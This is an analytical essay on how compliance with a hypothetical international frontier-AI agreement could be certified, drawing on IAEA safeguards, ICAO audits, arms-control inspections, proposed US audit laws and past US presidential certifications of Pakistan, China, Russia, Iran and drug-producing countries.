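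How much the IAIO detects would depend on the honesty of B's regulator. Let *r* be the chance that the regulator discovers a company's breach, *h* the chance that it then tells the IAIO, and *q* the chance that the IAIO finds the breach by itself. If the two searches are independent, the IAIO learns of the breach with probability

*d* = 1 − (1 − *rh*)(1 − *q*).

If *r* is 80 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, *d* is 82 per cent with an honest regulator, but falls to 10 per cent if the regulator hides everything it finds. That equals the rate of wrongful refusals in the first section's example, so the certificate would give B no reason to comply. The firewall therefore works when companies deceive their government, but not if the government is protecting them.

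Trager and colleagues acknowledge two other serious weaknesses. First, secrets could leak through the standards themselves. To set a sensible compute threshold, the IAIO would need to know roughly how efficient the best training methods are, but a state whose companies had just found a tenfold improvement would not want to reveal it.

They suggest copying the way the IAEA handles intelligence from governments, where a few staff members see the material under strict confidentiality rules and states can brief the director general in private. The IAIO could also adopt a standard that a state recommended without explaining why, though other states might find that standard less convincing. They expect such procedures to reduce the problem without solving it.

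The other weakness is the question of who would control the organisation. The great powers shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else, which made the IAEA easier to govern. Their interests in AI differ more, and each might use the IAIO to learn about the others' companies. Trager and colleagues leave open whether it should be a United Nations agency, an independent non-profit body or a public-private partnership. They suggest giving the states with the most advanced AI industries a greater say, which would mean that the United States and China help to run the body that certifies them. The IAEA's board does something similar by reserving seats for the ten most advanced nuclear states.

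Trager and colleagues observe that international organisations seem to work better with a permanent secretariat independent of the members. Yet they also suggest that the IAIO's governing body could elect staff for limited terms. This would make it even harder to refuse a certificate, because an auditor who hopes for another term would hesitate to fail a state that votes on their re-election.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major states could start the organisation and use trade policy to draw in others. No state has yet done so, but two older international bodies show how parts of the scheme work in practice.

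### How the IAEA judges a state

The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities and draws a conclusion about each state every year. It must determine whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the declared uranium and plutonium are where the state says and remain in peaceful use, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state has declared everything. A state with perfect accounts for its power stations could still have a secret enrichment plant.

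For B, counting the chips at the forty declared data centres tests whether the list is correct, but the list is incomplete because it omits a forty-first site.

The IAEA checks declared material under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. To judge completeness it also needs an additional protocol, a further agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements in force, and 137 of the 182 also had additional protocols. DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* reports that inspectors made more than 3,000 inspections that year at over 1,300 facilities. Their findings led to these conclusions:

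| Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use (the "broader conclusion") | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use, although an additional protocol was in force | 61 |
| Other conclusions, limited by the terms of the state's agreement | 39 |
| No full conclusion | 15 |

In June 2026, the IAEA's board discussed the results for 2025 (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026). According to the European Union's statement on that agenda item (EEAS, 2026), the broader conclusion still covered 75 states, and the IAEA was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force.

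The IAEA has not finished checking that those 63 states' declarations are complete, which takes much longer than checking that they are correct. It is not accusing the states of anything. An AI certifier would be in the same position for its first few years. It could honestly certify that B's declared chips were where B said they were, but not that B had no others. If a treaty offered only one kind of certificate, the certifier would have to either claim more than it had verified or refuse a state that had done nothing wrong.

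The IAEA does not draw a full conclusion about 15 states because it lacks evidence. These states still use an old version of a protocol for countries with little nuclear material, which suspends the duty to send an initial report on all of that material. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion. Withholding a conclusion is fairly easy in these cases, because the states have small nuclear programmes and can update the protocol.

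Iran has been much harder. The United States and Israel struck nuclear-related sites there in June 2025. On 2 February 2026, Iran's government told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The United States and Israel struck nuclear-related sites again in the conflict of February to April 2026. The IAEA stopped all verification under Iran's safeguards agreement after 28 February, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American think tank.

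An international certifier therefore has access only while the inspected state allows it and conditions are safe enough. B might also fear that a list of its data centres would be used to choose targets for attack. The treaty should specify what happens when inspections stop, since last year's certificate would otherwise stay valid while nobody was checking compliance.

IAEA inspectors do not decide alone whether a state has broken its obligations. In June 2025 the Board of Governors, which consists of member states, made a formal determination about Iran's failure to address outstanding safeguards concerns. Four governments recalled that decision in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but Trager and colleagues consider this route slow and highly politicised. It would be worse for AI, because the United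 States and China both have a veto there.

They also point out that inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty check the claims of states without nuclear weapons. The strongest military powers therefore accepted a certifier mainly for other states. An AI agreement would need a certifier for the two leading powers themselves.

Some proposals would copy the IAEA. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues arrange the options by how intrusive they are. States could report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, or an international body could audit their regulators. Under the most intrusive option, inspectors would search for large data centres and enter them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an agency that would begin by auditing compliance with common standards and might later send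 its own auditors into data centres to run tests. The paper recommends starting with pilot projects to find methods that do not spread secrets.

### What aviation audits measure

The IAIO resembles the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) more closely than the IAEA. ICAO, a UN agency, audits the national authorities that oversee aviation and publishes how far each state complies with its standards. Trager and colleagues list eight areas of oversight: five on regulation, such as a state's aviation laws and operating instructions, and three on implementation, such as licensing and whether the authority resolves safety problems.

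The results thus measure how well a government can supervise aviation, not how safe a particular airline is. A country with a weak aviation authority and few flights may go years without a crash and still score badly. In especially worrying cases, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern", meaning the state may be unable to properly oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air navigation services.

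ICAO cannot ban an airline, but governments use its standards when they decide which countries' airlines may land. The United States also assesses foreign aviation authorities itself. For AI, A could likewise accept an international audit of B as evidence and still make the final decision itself.

ICAO also helps states that fail its audits. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved its safety concern. An international certifier has an advantage here, because a state would probably not want to train a rival's regulators. Offering help also makes it easier to distinguish a government that cannot enforce its rules from one that does not want to.

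Trager and colleagues find aviation's record encouraging. The number of accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. This is weak evidence that the audits work, since aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly over that period.

In aviation, outsiders can also check the certifier's work, which may not be possible in AI. Crashes are public, and investigators can trace them to oversight failures that the auditors missed. An undeclared training run may never be discovered, so the IAIO could rate a state highly for years without anyone learning that the rating was wrong.

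### Who inspects under arms control treaties

Neither ICAO nor the IAEA was designed to settle disputes between two rival powers about their most important technology. Arms control treaties are a closer precedent. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines who inspects under such treaties, using a dataset of 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements between 1959 and 2015. The study was part of an online research sprint by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

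The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms from treaties between two states (95 per cent). They do so in 53 per cent of the 38 mechanisms from treaties with more members. A body created by the treaty carries out the inspections in another 26 per cent, and an existing outside body does so in the remaining 21 per cent.

International bodies have a larger role when one party suspects another of a violation. They run 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which investigate suspected violations, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. They also tend to have access to whole areas, whereas states inspecting each other usually examine particular items in detail.

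Chennery and colleagues conclude that the credibility of institutions matters in hostile situations. For AI, they recommend starting with bilateral oversight of laboratories by governments while building towards an international inspectorate.

The data show only what negotiators wrote into treaties, not how often anyone used a mechanism or whether it caught a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, for instance, have never been used. Thirteen mechanisms is also a very small sample, and any from the same treaty would reflect a single negotiation. The dataset ends in 2015 and covers arms control, where inspectors usually look for physical objects.

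If the United States and China agreed to inspections, precedent from bilateral agreements suggests that each would send its own inspectors. Both have the experts and a strong motive to find the other's violations. But that motive also makes their findings suspect, so the two governments might do better to collect the evidence jointly and let a small panel with members from other countries decide disputed cases.

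The possible certifiers compare as follows:

| Certifier | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner state | Whatever B allows a rival to see | High, if it has frontier developers of its own | Low, because it competes with B | Complete in law, but other business with B can interfere |
| IAIO | Mostly the records of B's regulator | Limited unless leading states share what they know | Depends on who controls the board and the staff | It can withhold a certificate, but its largest members may object |
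| Inspectorate like the IAEA | Its own visits, for as long as B permits them | It would have to recruit from a small pool of specialists | Better than a rival's, if no member controls it | It can decline to draw a conclusion, while member states decide on violations |
| Company auditor | Potentially code, logs and staff | Potentially high, but methods are immature | Weak if the company chooses and pays it | It can write a bad report, but cannot judge the state |

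### Company auditors as a source of evidence

An auditor working for a company could see records that the company would not show a foreign inspector. A state could use the auditor's reports as evidence for its certificate, but their value would depend on who pays for them, what the auditor is asked to determine and who may read them.

The Illinois legislature went further than other American states in 2026 when it passed SB 315, which requires yearly audits by independent third parties starting in 2028. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, this requirement is the main difference between the bill and the corresponding laws in California and New York.

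Congress has considered a national system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released a broad discussion draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws. In July 2026 they followed it with the FRONTIER Act. The bill provides for two kinds of outside review, as the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the accompanying Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) set out:

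| | Annual audit | Ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over three years |
| Reviewer | An independent third party with proven competence | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Question | Did the company substantially comply with its own published safety framework? | Do its precautions keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level? |
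| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who hires the reviewer | The company, which may not make payment depend on the result | The company |
| Who sees the findings | The public, the Commerce Department and law officers receive a redacted report | Commerce receives each report when the company does, and the public sees a redacted version |

Both apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would need the ongoing assessment.

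The bill tries to keep the annual auditor honest. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the lead auditor must sign the results. The auditor can examine all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, but the company may forbid it to copy documents or take notes. These rules do not stop a company from hiring a different auditor after a bad report. The sponsors seem aware of this risk, since the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether the licensed reviewers were independent of the industry.

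The annual audit tests a company against a framework the company writes for itself. A company can weaken such a framework without breaking it, as the change in Anthropic's policy showed. The bill limits this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements and making companies publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

The question in the ongoing assessment is more useful but harder to answer. The bill defines an acceptable level of mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about that, as the two officials did about Astra.

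Reviewers also lack established methods. Commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methodologies that do not yet exist. A law can quickly create demand for auditors, but without agreed methods their signatures will mean little to a foreign government.

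China would also see very little of the evidence. Companies could remove trade secrets, security details and anything that might endanger national security from the public reports. It is unclear how much of an annual audit even the Commerce Department would see, because one provision of the bill gives it a redacted copy, while another requires companies to send it an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. The department could demand the full text of an ongoing assessment, but China would have to trust the department's account of it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so the reports could not reassure China about an American government project.

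Forest certification offers a model for a partial remedy. Trager and colleagues describe how more than forty organisations check forests and wood companies against the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, and how a separate body oversees them all. A and B could likewise approve a common list of auditors and inspect their work together. An approved auditor could then send both governments a signed answer to a narrow question, such as whether a company had declared every run above 10²⁷ FLOP, while keeping the underlying records inside the company. California lawmakers have considered a related idea, a register of AI auditors.

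Like the Liccardo-Kiley bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would bar states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers, and its sponsors name SB 315 among the laws they want to displace.

A competing proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would leave states free to set stricter rules. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and were still seeking advice on the text. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and Maloy said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The announcement does not explain who would pay these reviewers or receive their findings.

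Some companies have promised more than the law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. These evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer every day, so they could notice an undeclared training run that a yearly auditor would miss.

But a company that makes a voluntary pledge can also set its terms, including who pays the evaluators and what they may tell outsiders. OpenAI, for example, could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed reviewers who found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, whether or not the company agreed. Embedded evaluators would be useful to A's certifier only if B gave them a similar duty to report undeclared runs and A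 had assurance that the reports reached it.

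## How American presidents have certified other states' compliance

Even a timely evaluator's report may have no effect if A's certifier has already decided to sign. American presidents have often been tempted to certify regardless of the evidence, because Congress has made aid, arms sales, nuclear exports and sanctions relief depend on a president's written finding about another government. Critics say that presidents certify whatever their foreign policy requires. The records on Pakistan, China, Russia, Iran and the drug-producing countries support this claim for some years and contradict it for others. Much of the difference comes from what the president had to certify under each law and whether the law also allowed a waiver.

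### Pakistan's nuclear programme

In 1979 the Carter administration suspended aid to Pakistan after discovering that it was building a plant at Kahuta to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, to a few per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for bombs. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. The Reagan administration wanted to arm the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, and in 1981 it persuaded Congress to waive the ban on aid for several years.

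Congress added the Pressler Amendment in August 1985. As codified in *22 USC 2375*, it barred military aid and sales of military equipment to Pakistan unless the president certified during the fiscal year that Pakistan did not "possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the proposed aid would "reduce significantly the risk" that it would possess one. An opinion article in Dawn, *The correct narrative on Pressler*, calls the first finding factual and the second judgemental, and argues that the amendment favoured continued aid. The drafting history supports this argument, since the text replaced a stricter amendment by Senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn that would also have required the president to certify that Pakistan was not developing a bomb.

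The president could not honestly have signed that certification. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) summarizes what American agencies believed at the time. In 1985 the National Intelligence Council thought Pakistan probably had a workable design and was a year or two from having enough highly enriched uranium for a device. A 1986 memorandum from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported that Pakistan had made enough for one or more devices, violating its promise to make only low-enriched uranium. By 1987 Pakistan could produce enough highly enriched uranium for about one bomb a year.

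American officials confronted Pakistan with some of this evidence. In August 1987 Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent, despite the 5 per cent ceiling Zia had accepted in talks with Reagan. Zia laughed this off and said the US government "will have to accept my word", according to declassified cables in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). A year earlier, Pakistani officials had told Representative Stephen Solarz that independent verification would intrude on their sovereignty.

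None of the evidence showed that Pakistan had assembled a bomb, and Reagan kept certifying that it did not possess one. A newspaper report in a CIA file, posted online by The Black Vault, contrasted his October 1986 certificate with intelligence that officials considered reliable. That intelligence indicated that Pakistan was a couple of turns of a screwdriver away from a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, some officials feared that a truthful answer from Pakistan would make certification impossible.

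The next certificate divided the administration. Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan to sign. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the arms control agency, asked him to wait, because aid deliveries would not restart until December anyway and a delay would keep up the pressure on Pakistan to stop enriching uranium. Reagan signed on 17 December 1987. The same day, a jury convicted Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born businessman, over an attempt to export materials for Pakistan's nuclear programme, including a special steel used in enrichment machines. Twelve days later, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that Pakistan's procurement network could not exist without the government's approval, protection and funding.

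Reagan's *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1987) makes both findings in a single sentence and gives no reasons. Reagan's memorandum of November 1988 and George H. W. Bush's of October 1989 repeat the sentence word for word. The three documents do not show that anything in Pakistan had changed in the meantime, or how sure either president was.

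In 1990 Bush did not certify Pakistan, and military and financial aid stopped. The evidence had become harder to dismiss. According to a 1991 intelligence estimate, Pakistan had a viable weapon design and components that it could assemble at short notice. Washington also needed Pakistan less, because the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. The refusal alone does not show which reason was decisive, but Bush had still certified Pakistan in October 1989, after the Soviet withdrawal, which suggests that the end of the Soviet war was not enough by itself.

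The sales affected included 28 F-16 fighter aircraft that the United States never delivered under the original order. Senator Larry Pressler said in the Congressional Record (1995) that Pakistan had paid about $650 million for 17 of them. Pakistan later tried to regain certification. A summary of a British Foreign Office file, *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), describes a meeting in Islamabad with the American envoy Reginald Bartholomew. The Pakistanis said they had met two conditions, on producing highly enriched uranium and on converting it into metal. They would not destroy their existing bomb cores, for domestic political reasons. Bartholomew welcomed the two steps but said the president could not possibly certify Pakistan while it kept the cores. Pakistan tested nuclear devices in 1998.

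The Pressler Amendment originally contained no waiver, but the Solarz Amendment, also passed in 1985, did. It required the United States to cut off aid to a government that illegally sought American material for a nuclear weapon. On 15 January 1988, within a month of Reagan's certificate of December 1987, the White House accepted that the Pervez case met this test, but Reagan waived the penalty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Agrees to Continued Aid to Pakistan*, the White House reasoned that a ban would harm American strategic interests, destabilise South Asia and probably fail to stop a Pakistani bomb. The statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) adds that Pakistan had pledged to tighten its procurement procedures. The same day, Reagan also waived, until April 1990, the older ban on aid to countries with enrichment programmes (White House, 1988).

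Congress later gave presidents the power to waive the Pressler restriction too. President George W. Bush used that power after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The order in JURIST's *Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan Documents* lifts the restriction without certifying anything about Pakistan's bombs, which Pakistan had already tested openly.

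### Nuclear trade with China

In July 1985, the United States and China signed an agreement that would let American companies sell nuclear reactors to China. Congress accepted it that December in Public Law 99-183, but allowed no exports until the president had made several findings. One was that arrangements for exchanging information and visiting sites had been "designed to be effective" in keeping the exports in peaceful use. Another was that, based on all available information, including intelligence, China was not violating a clause of the Atomic Energy Act about helping other countries get nuclear weapons. In 1990, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, Congress suspended the agreement and also required China to give "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping, and would not help, any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them.

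China had a poor nonproliferation record. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had given Pakistan nuclear material and expertise, and perhaps information on weapon design. In the 1990s it helped Pakistan with a plutonium production reactor, and a Chinese entity supplied ring magnets for Pakistan's enrichment programme. In May 1996 the Clinton administration decided not to impose sanctions over the magnets, because the law required a wilful act and the administration had no proof that China's leaders had approved the sale. China then promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside international inspection. In 1997 it issued nuclear export controls and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters. It also assured Washington that year that it would begin no new nuclear projects in Iran.

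President Bill Clinton signed the certificates on 12 January 1998. Congress did not block them, and trade became legally possible that March. In 2007 the American company Westinghouse signed contracts to supply four reactors. China tightened its controls but kept building power reactors in Pakistan under international safeguards. The United States later objected that some of these reactors went beyond the exceptions China had claimed when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

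Clinton also needed something like a waiver. The 1990 law allowed him to end the suspension only if China had made progress on political reform or he found that ending it was in the national interest. He relied on the national interest, which let him certify without implying that China's politics had improved.

China had to qualify for this certificate only once. The United States had gained leverage by delaying it. No president signed it for twelve years, although American reactor makers wanted the business, and China made its most specific promises in the last two of those years.

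### Paying Russia to dismantle weapons

In 1991 Congress created what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which paid to destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons left by the Soviet Union. Before a country could receive money, the president had to certify that it was "committed to", among other things, spending its own resources on the work, helping the United States verify the destruction, complying with all relevant arms control agreements and respecting human rights.

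The Clinton administration certified Russia throughout the 1990s, including while Russian forces were bombing Chechnya. American officials also had long-standing doubts about whether Russia had disclosed all its chemical weapons and about secret military laboratories that had worked on biological weapons.

In April 2002 the administration of George W. Bush concluded that it could not certify Russia's commitment to arms control agreements because of those doubts about chemical and biological weapons. Work continued under existing contracts, but the Pentagon could not begin new projects. This was awkward for Bush, who wanted the weapons destroyed and signed a nuclear arms treaty with President Vladimir Putin in Moscow the following month. He asked Congress for a waiver, though he could have argued that a government that accepts money to destroy its weapons is "committed to" arms control.

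Congress first let Bush waive the conditions for a few weeks, until the end of September 2002. New projects stalled again until December, when the defence authorisation act allowed him to waive them year by year for three years. For each waiver he had to state that it was necessary for national security, explain why he could not certify Russia and describe a plan to improve its compliance. He used the power in January 2003. Congress repealed the conditions in 2007.

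No public evidence suggests that losing the certificate led Russia to open its military biological laboratories. The penalty gave Russia little reason to do so, because stopping the money mainly delayed the destruction of weapons that could have threatened Americans.

### The Iran nuclear agreement

Under the nuclear agreement of 2015, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, passed two months before the agreement, required the president to tell Congress every 90 days whether he could certify four things:

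- Iran was "transparently, verifiably, and fully implementing" the agreement.
- It had committed no material breach, or had cured any it had committed.
- It had done nothing, openly or secretly, that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme.
- The suspension of sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to Iran's measures and "vital to the national security interests of the United States".

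The IAEA, whose inspectors worked inside Iran's declared plants, reported that Iran was implementing its commitments. In 2016 Iran had twice slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and had then corrected the excess.

President Trump certified Iran in April and July 2017 but refused to do so on 13 October. In his speech he accused Iran of several violations, including one involving the heavy water, but the administration based its formal decision on the last of the four findings, that sanctions relief was no longer proportionate to what Iran had done. Trump had called the agreement one of the worst deals the United States had ever made, and the finding depended on his opinion of it, which an inspection report could not have refuted.

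Trump's refusal to issue the certificate did not restore any sanctions on Iran. It gave Congress 60 days to restore them by a fast procedure, but Congress did not. Iran was still complying, and it kept its sanctions relief because other laws let the president waive the sanctions for a few months at a time. Trump renewed those waivers in January 2018, and they lasted until he withdrew from the nuclear agreement on 8 May. Iran stayed within the main nuclear limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019.

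### Drug control and Colombia

The Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986 began the longest-running of these systems. Each year the president listed the main countries where people produced illegal drugs or moved them towards the United States. The United States withheld half of most aid to a listed country until the president certified that its government had "cooperated fully" or had taken adequate steps on its own. If the president did not certify a country, it lost most of its aid, and the United States voted against loans to it at the development banks. The president could also continue aid by finding that America's vital national interests required it.

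Clinton decertified Colombia in 1996 and 1997. The Cali cartel had helped fund President Ernesto Samper's election campaign, and the cartels had deeply corrupted Colombian politics. Yet Colombia's police, with American help, had captured most of the Cali cartel's leaders in 1995. In February 1997 Mexico arrested the head of its own anti-drug agency on suspicion of working for a cartel. Later that month Clinton certified Mexico, one of America's largest trading partners, as fully cooperative, the same day he decertified Colombia. In 1998 Clinton again denied Colombia full certification but granted it a vital-interest waiver, and in 1999, with Samper out of office, he certified it fully.

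Mexico and other Latin American governments resented these yearly judgments, and in 2002 Congress reversed the presumption. The president still lists the main countries, but aid now continues unless he designates one as having "failed demonstrably" over the previous twelve months to make "substantial efforts" against drugs. Even then he can continue the aid if it is vital to American interests.

The difference is large for a country with a mixed record. Under the old law, its aid stayed frozen unless the president called it fully cooperative, even if its cooperation was doubtful. Under the new law, the country passes unless the president lists it as a failure, so passing means only that he did not accuse it of making too little effort.

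In September 2025 Trump designated Colombia, the country's first designation since the 1990s. The determination, dated 8 September (Federal Register, *Presidential Determination on Major Drug Transit or Major Illicit Drug Producing Countries*, 2025), blamed Colombia's political leadership for record cocaine production but praised its security forces, according to TRT World's *US to add Afghanistan, Colombia to list of countries*. President Gustavo Petro replied that dozens of police officers and soldiers had died fighting traffickers. His ambassador had warned that the decision might cost about $100 million in programmes unrelated to drugs, but Trump declared the aid vital.

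The latest determination went to Congress on 15 September 2026. It lists 23 major drug-producing or drug-transit countries and designates four of them as having failed to comply: Afghanistan, Bolivia, Burma and Colombia, according to News India Times' *India on Trump's list of 'Major' drug producing or drug transit countries* (2026). Noroeste's *Trump exige a México perseguir a narcoterroristas y funcionarios corruptos* reports that the president again declared aid to Bolivia, Burma and Colombia vital, so only Afghanistan did not receive a waiver.

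Colombia's case is odd because Trump likes its new president, Abelardo de la Espriella. According to Alsema (2026), in *US maintains Colombia "failed demonstrably" in fighting drug trafficking*, Trump blamed the failure "solely" on the previous government and offered to consider lifting the designation if Colombia made progress on eradicating coca and dismantling armed trafficking networks. De la Espriella had been in office for little more than five weeks of the twelve months under review. Knox (2026), in *Colombia and Bolivia 'failed demonstrably' to counter illegal drugs*, reports that Trump also expressed confidence in Bolivia's new government, crediting it with extraditing a wanted trafficker but noting that it had not yet reduced coca cultivation.

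Venezuela, by contrast, left the list of failures after American forces removed President Nicolás Maduro. The determination credits measures taken by the interim government of Delcy Rodríguez. El Espectador's *EE. UU. mantiene descertificación a Colombia* reports that Venezuela is still among the 23 main countries. Venezuela's conduct may well have improved, but its relations with Washington changed even more, and the published reasons do not show how much each change affected the decision.

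China also avoided a designation, although the determination calls it the world's largest producer of many of the chemicals traffickers use to make fentanyl and methamphetamine. The law permits this because it bases designation on a country's efforts rather than the quantity of chemicals it produces. Under that standard, outsiders can't tell whether Trump thought China's efforts were substantial or preferred not to accuse it shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

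### How the wording changed what presidents could sign

The laws asked about very different kinds of fact:

| Words in the law | What the president had to judge | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" | Whether an object existed on the day he signed | Little for a finished bomb, much for a set of parts |
| Aid will "reduce significantly the risk" of possession | The future effect of his own policy | Very wide |
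| China is not in violation of the Atomic Energy Act's clause | Past help to other states, and progress towards ending it | Wide |
| Russia is "committed to" complying with agreements | A government's intentions | Very wide |
| Iran is "fully implementing" the agreement | Conduct that inspectors could check | Narrow |
| Sanctions relief is "appropriate and proportionate" | Whether the bargain was fair | Almost unlimited |
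| A country "cooperated fully" on drugs | All its efforts against drugs | Wide |
| A country "failed demonstrably" to make "substantial efforts" | A year's effort, with aid continuing by default | Wide |

The word "possess" protected Pakistan for five years, although it looks like the strictest word in the table. Reagan could say truthfully, as far as anyone has shown, that Pakistan had no assembled bomb, even though this was nearly useless for judging how soon it could have one. Bartholomew later treated the separate cores as enough to count as possession. Both readings fit the text, so a president could switch from one to the other without any change in the law.

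Congress would have done better to make aid depend on Pakistan's enrichment level, which the United States could observe. Zia had promised not to enrich above 5 per cent, and by 1987 American officials said they had evidence of enrichment above 90 per cent. Adelman wanted to make a verifiable halt to enrichment above 5 per cent a condition of continued aid. Congress instead made aid depend on whether Pakistan possessed a bomb, so the president could truthfully certify compliance until the last step of building one, when cutting off aid could do least to prevent it.

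An AI agreement could repeat this mistake. Officials could easily certify that "B does not possess a superintelligent system" until it became false, and no official could be sure when that had happened. The hypothetical criterion about unannounced training runs is less ambitious, but B can break it months before a dangerous model exists.

Wording about intention gives a certifier a different kind of freedom. Clinton could certify that Russia was "committed to" human rights during the Chechen war because a state can, at least on paper, remain committed to them however often it violates them. The China law allowed something similar more openly. The clause it referred to covers states that have helped others towards nuclear weapons and have not, "in the President's judgment", made sufficient progress towards stopping. Clinton could therefore weigh China's new promises against its past exports.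 That is a sensible way to treat a reforming state, but the same clause would let a less careful president accept promises in place of conduct.

The word "vital" had opposite effects in the drug laws and the Iran law. In the drug laws, it lets a president continue aid to a state that has failed to comply, while the failure stays on the record. In the Iran law, it was part of the certificate, so a president could refuse to certify Iran's compliance even after inspectors had confirmed it. In the first section's inequality, Pakistan had a very low *d*, since its enrichment went unpenalized from 1985 to 1989, and Iran had a high *f*. A low *d* or a high *f* weakens the incentive to comply.

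A's government should therefore leave the question of whether chip sales to B are wise out of its frontier AI certificate. It is entitled to stop the sales if it thinks they are unwise, but if it does so by calling B non-compliant when B has kept its commitments, B learns that its conduct makes no difference.

### How the waivers worked

An honest negative finding is easier for a president to make when a waiver lets him keep a policy he cares about. The clearest evidence is two decisions Reagan made within a month. In December 1987 he could keep military aid flowing only by certifying that Pakistan had no bomb, so he certified it. In January 1988, when a waiver let him send the aid anyway, he accepted that Pakistan had broken the procurement rule. Bush's treatment of Russia fits the same pattern, because he asked for a waiver when he might have stretched the finding instead.

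A waiver provision can weaken the threat of sanctions because the target government can expect the president to use it. Representative James Leach told a hearing in 1987 that the Solarz Amendment put the administration "so much on the spot that a national security waiver is virtually inevitable". He wanted intermediate sanctions such as a partial cut in aid. Norman Wulf of the arms control agency similarly suggested withholding certain deliveries, such as radar aircraft, until Pakistan reduced its enrichment. A limited penalty that a president is willing to impose may influence a government more than a total cut-off that he will always waive.

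The cases also differ in how long a waiver lasted and what the president had to explain. The Russian waiver expired every year and came with reasons and a plan, so Congress regularly learned what was still wrong. Reagan's waiver of the enrichment ban ran for more than two years, on a finding that aid was in the national interest. Colombia has failed twice in a row and kept its aid both times. If that continues, its government may reasonably treat the designation as criticism with no material consequence.

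In the AI example, A's law could divide the 200,000 chips. If the certifier found a breach, the president might be allowed to release up to 50,000 of them for a stated reason, for no more than six months, while the certifier's finding stayed public and unchanged. B would lose three-quarters of its shipment even if the president used the full waiver. He would be less tempted to pressure the certifier because he could use the waiver to protect whatever he needed from B. The division could still fail if Congress later loosened the limit, as it did with the Pressler Amendment when it let presidents waive it after Pakistan's 1998 tests.

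A law with no waiver can also prevent a president from rewarding partial compliance. Pakistan said it had met two of three conditions, but the United States could give it nothing in return because the law depended only on whether Pakistan possessed a nuclear device. If each condition had been certified separately, the United States could have released some of the equipment in return for the steps Pakistan had taken, provided inspectors had confirmed them.

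### Did presidents certify whatever policy required?

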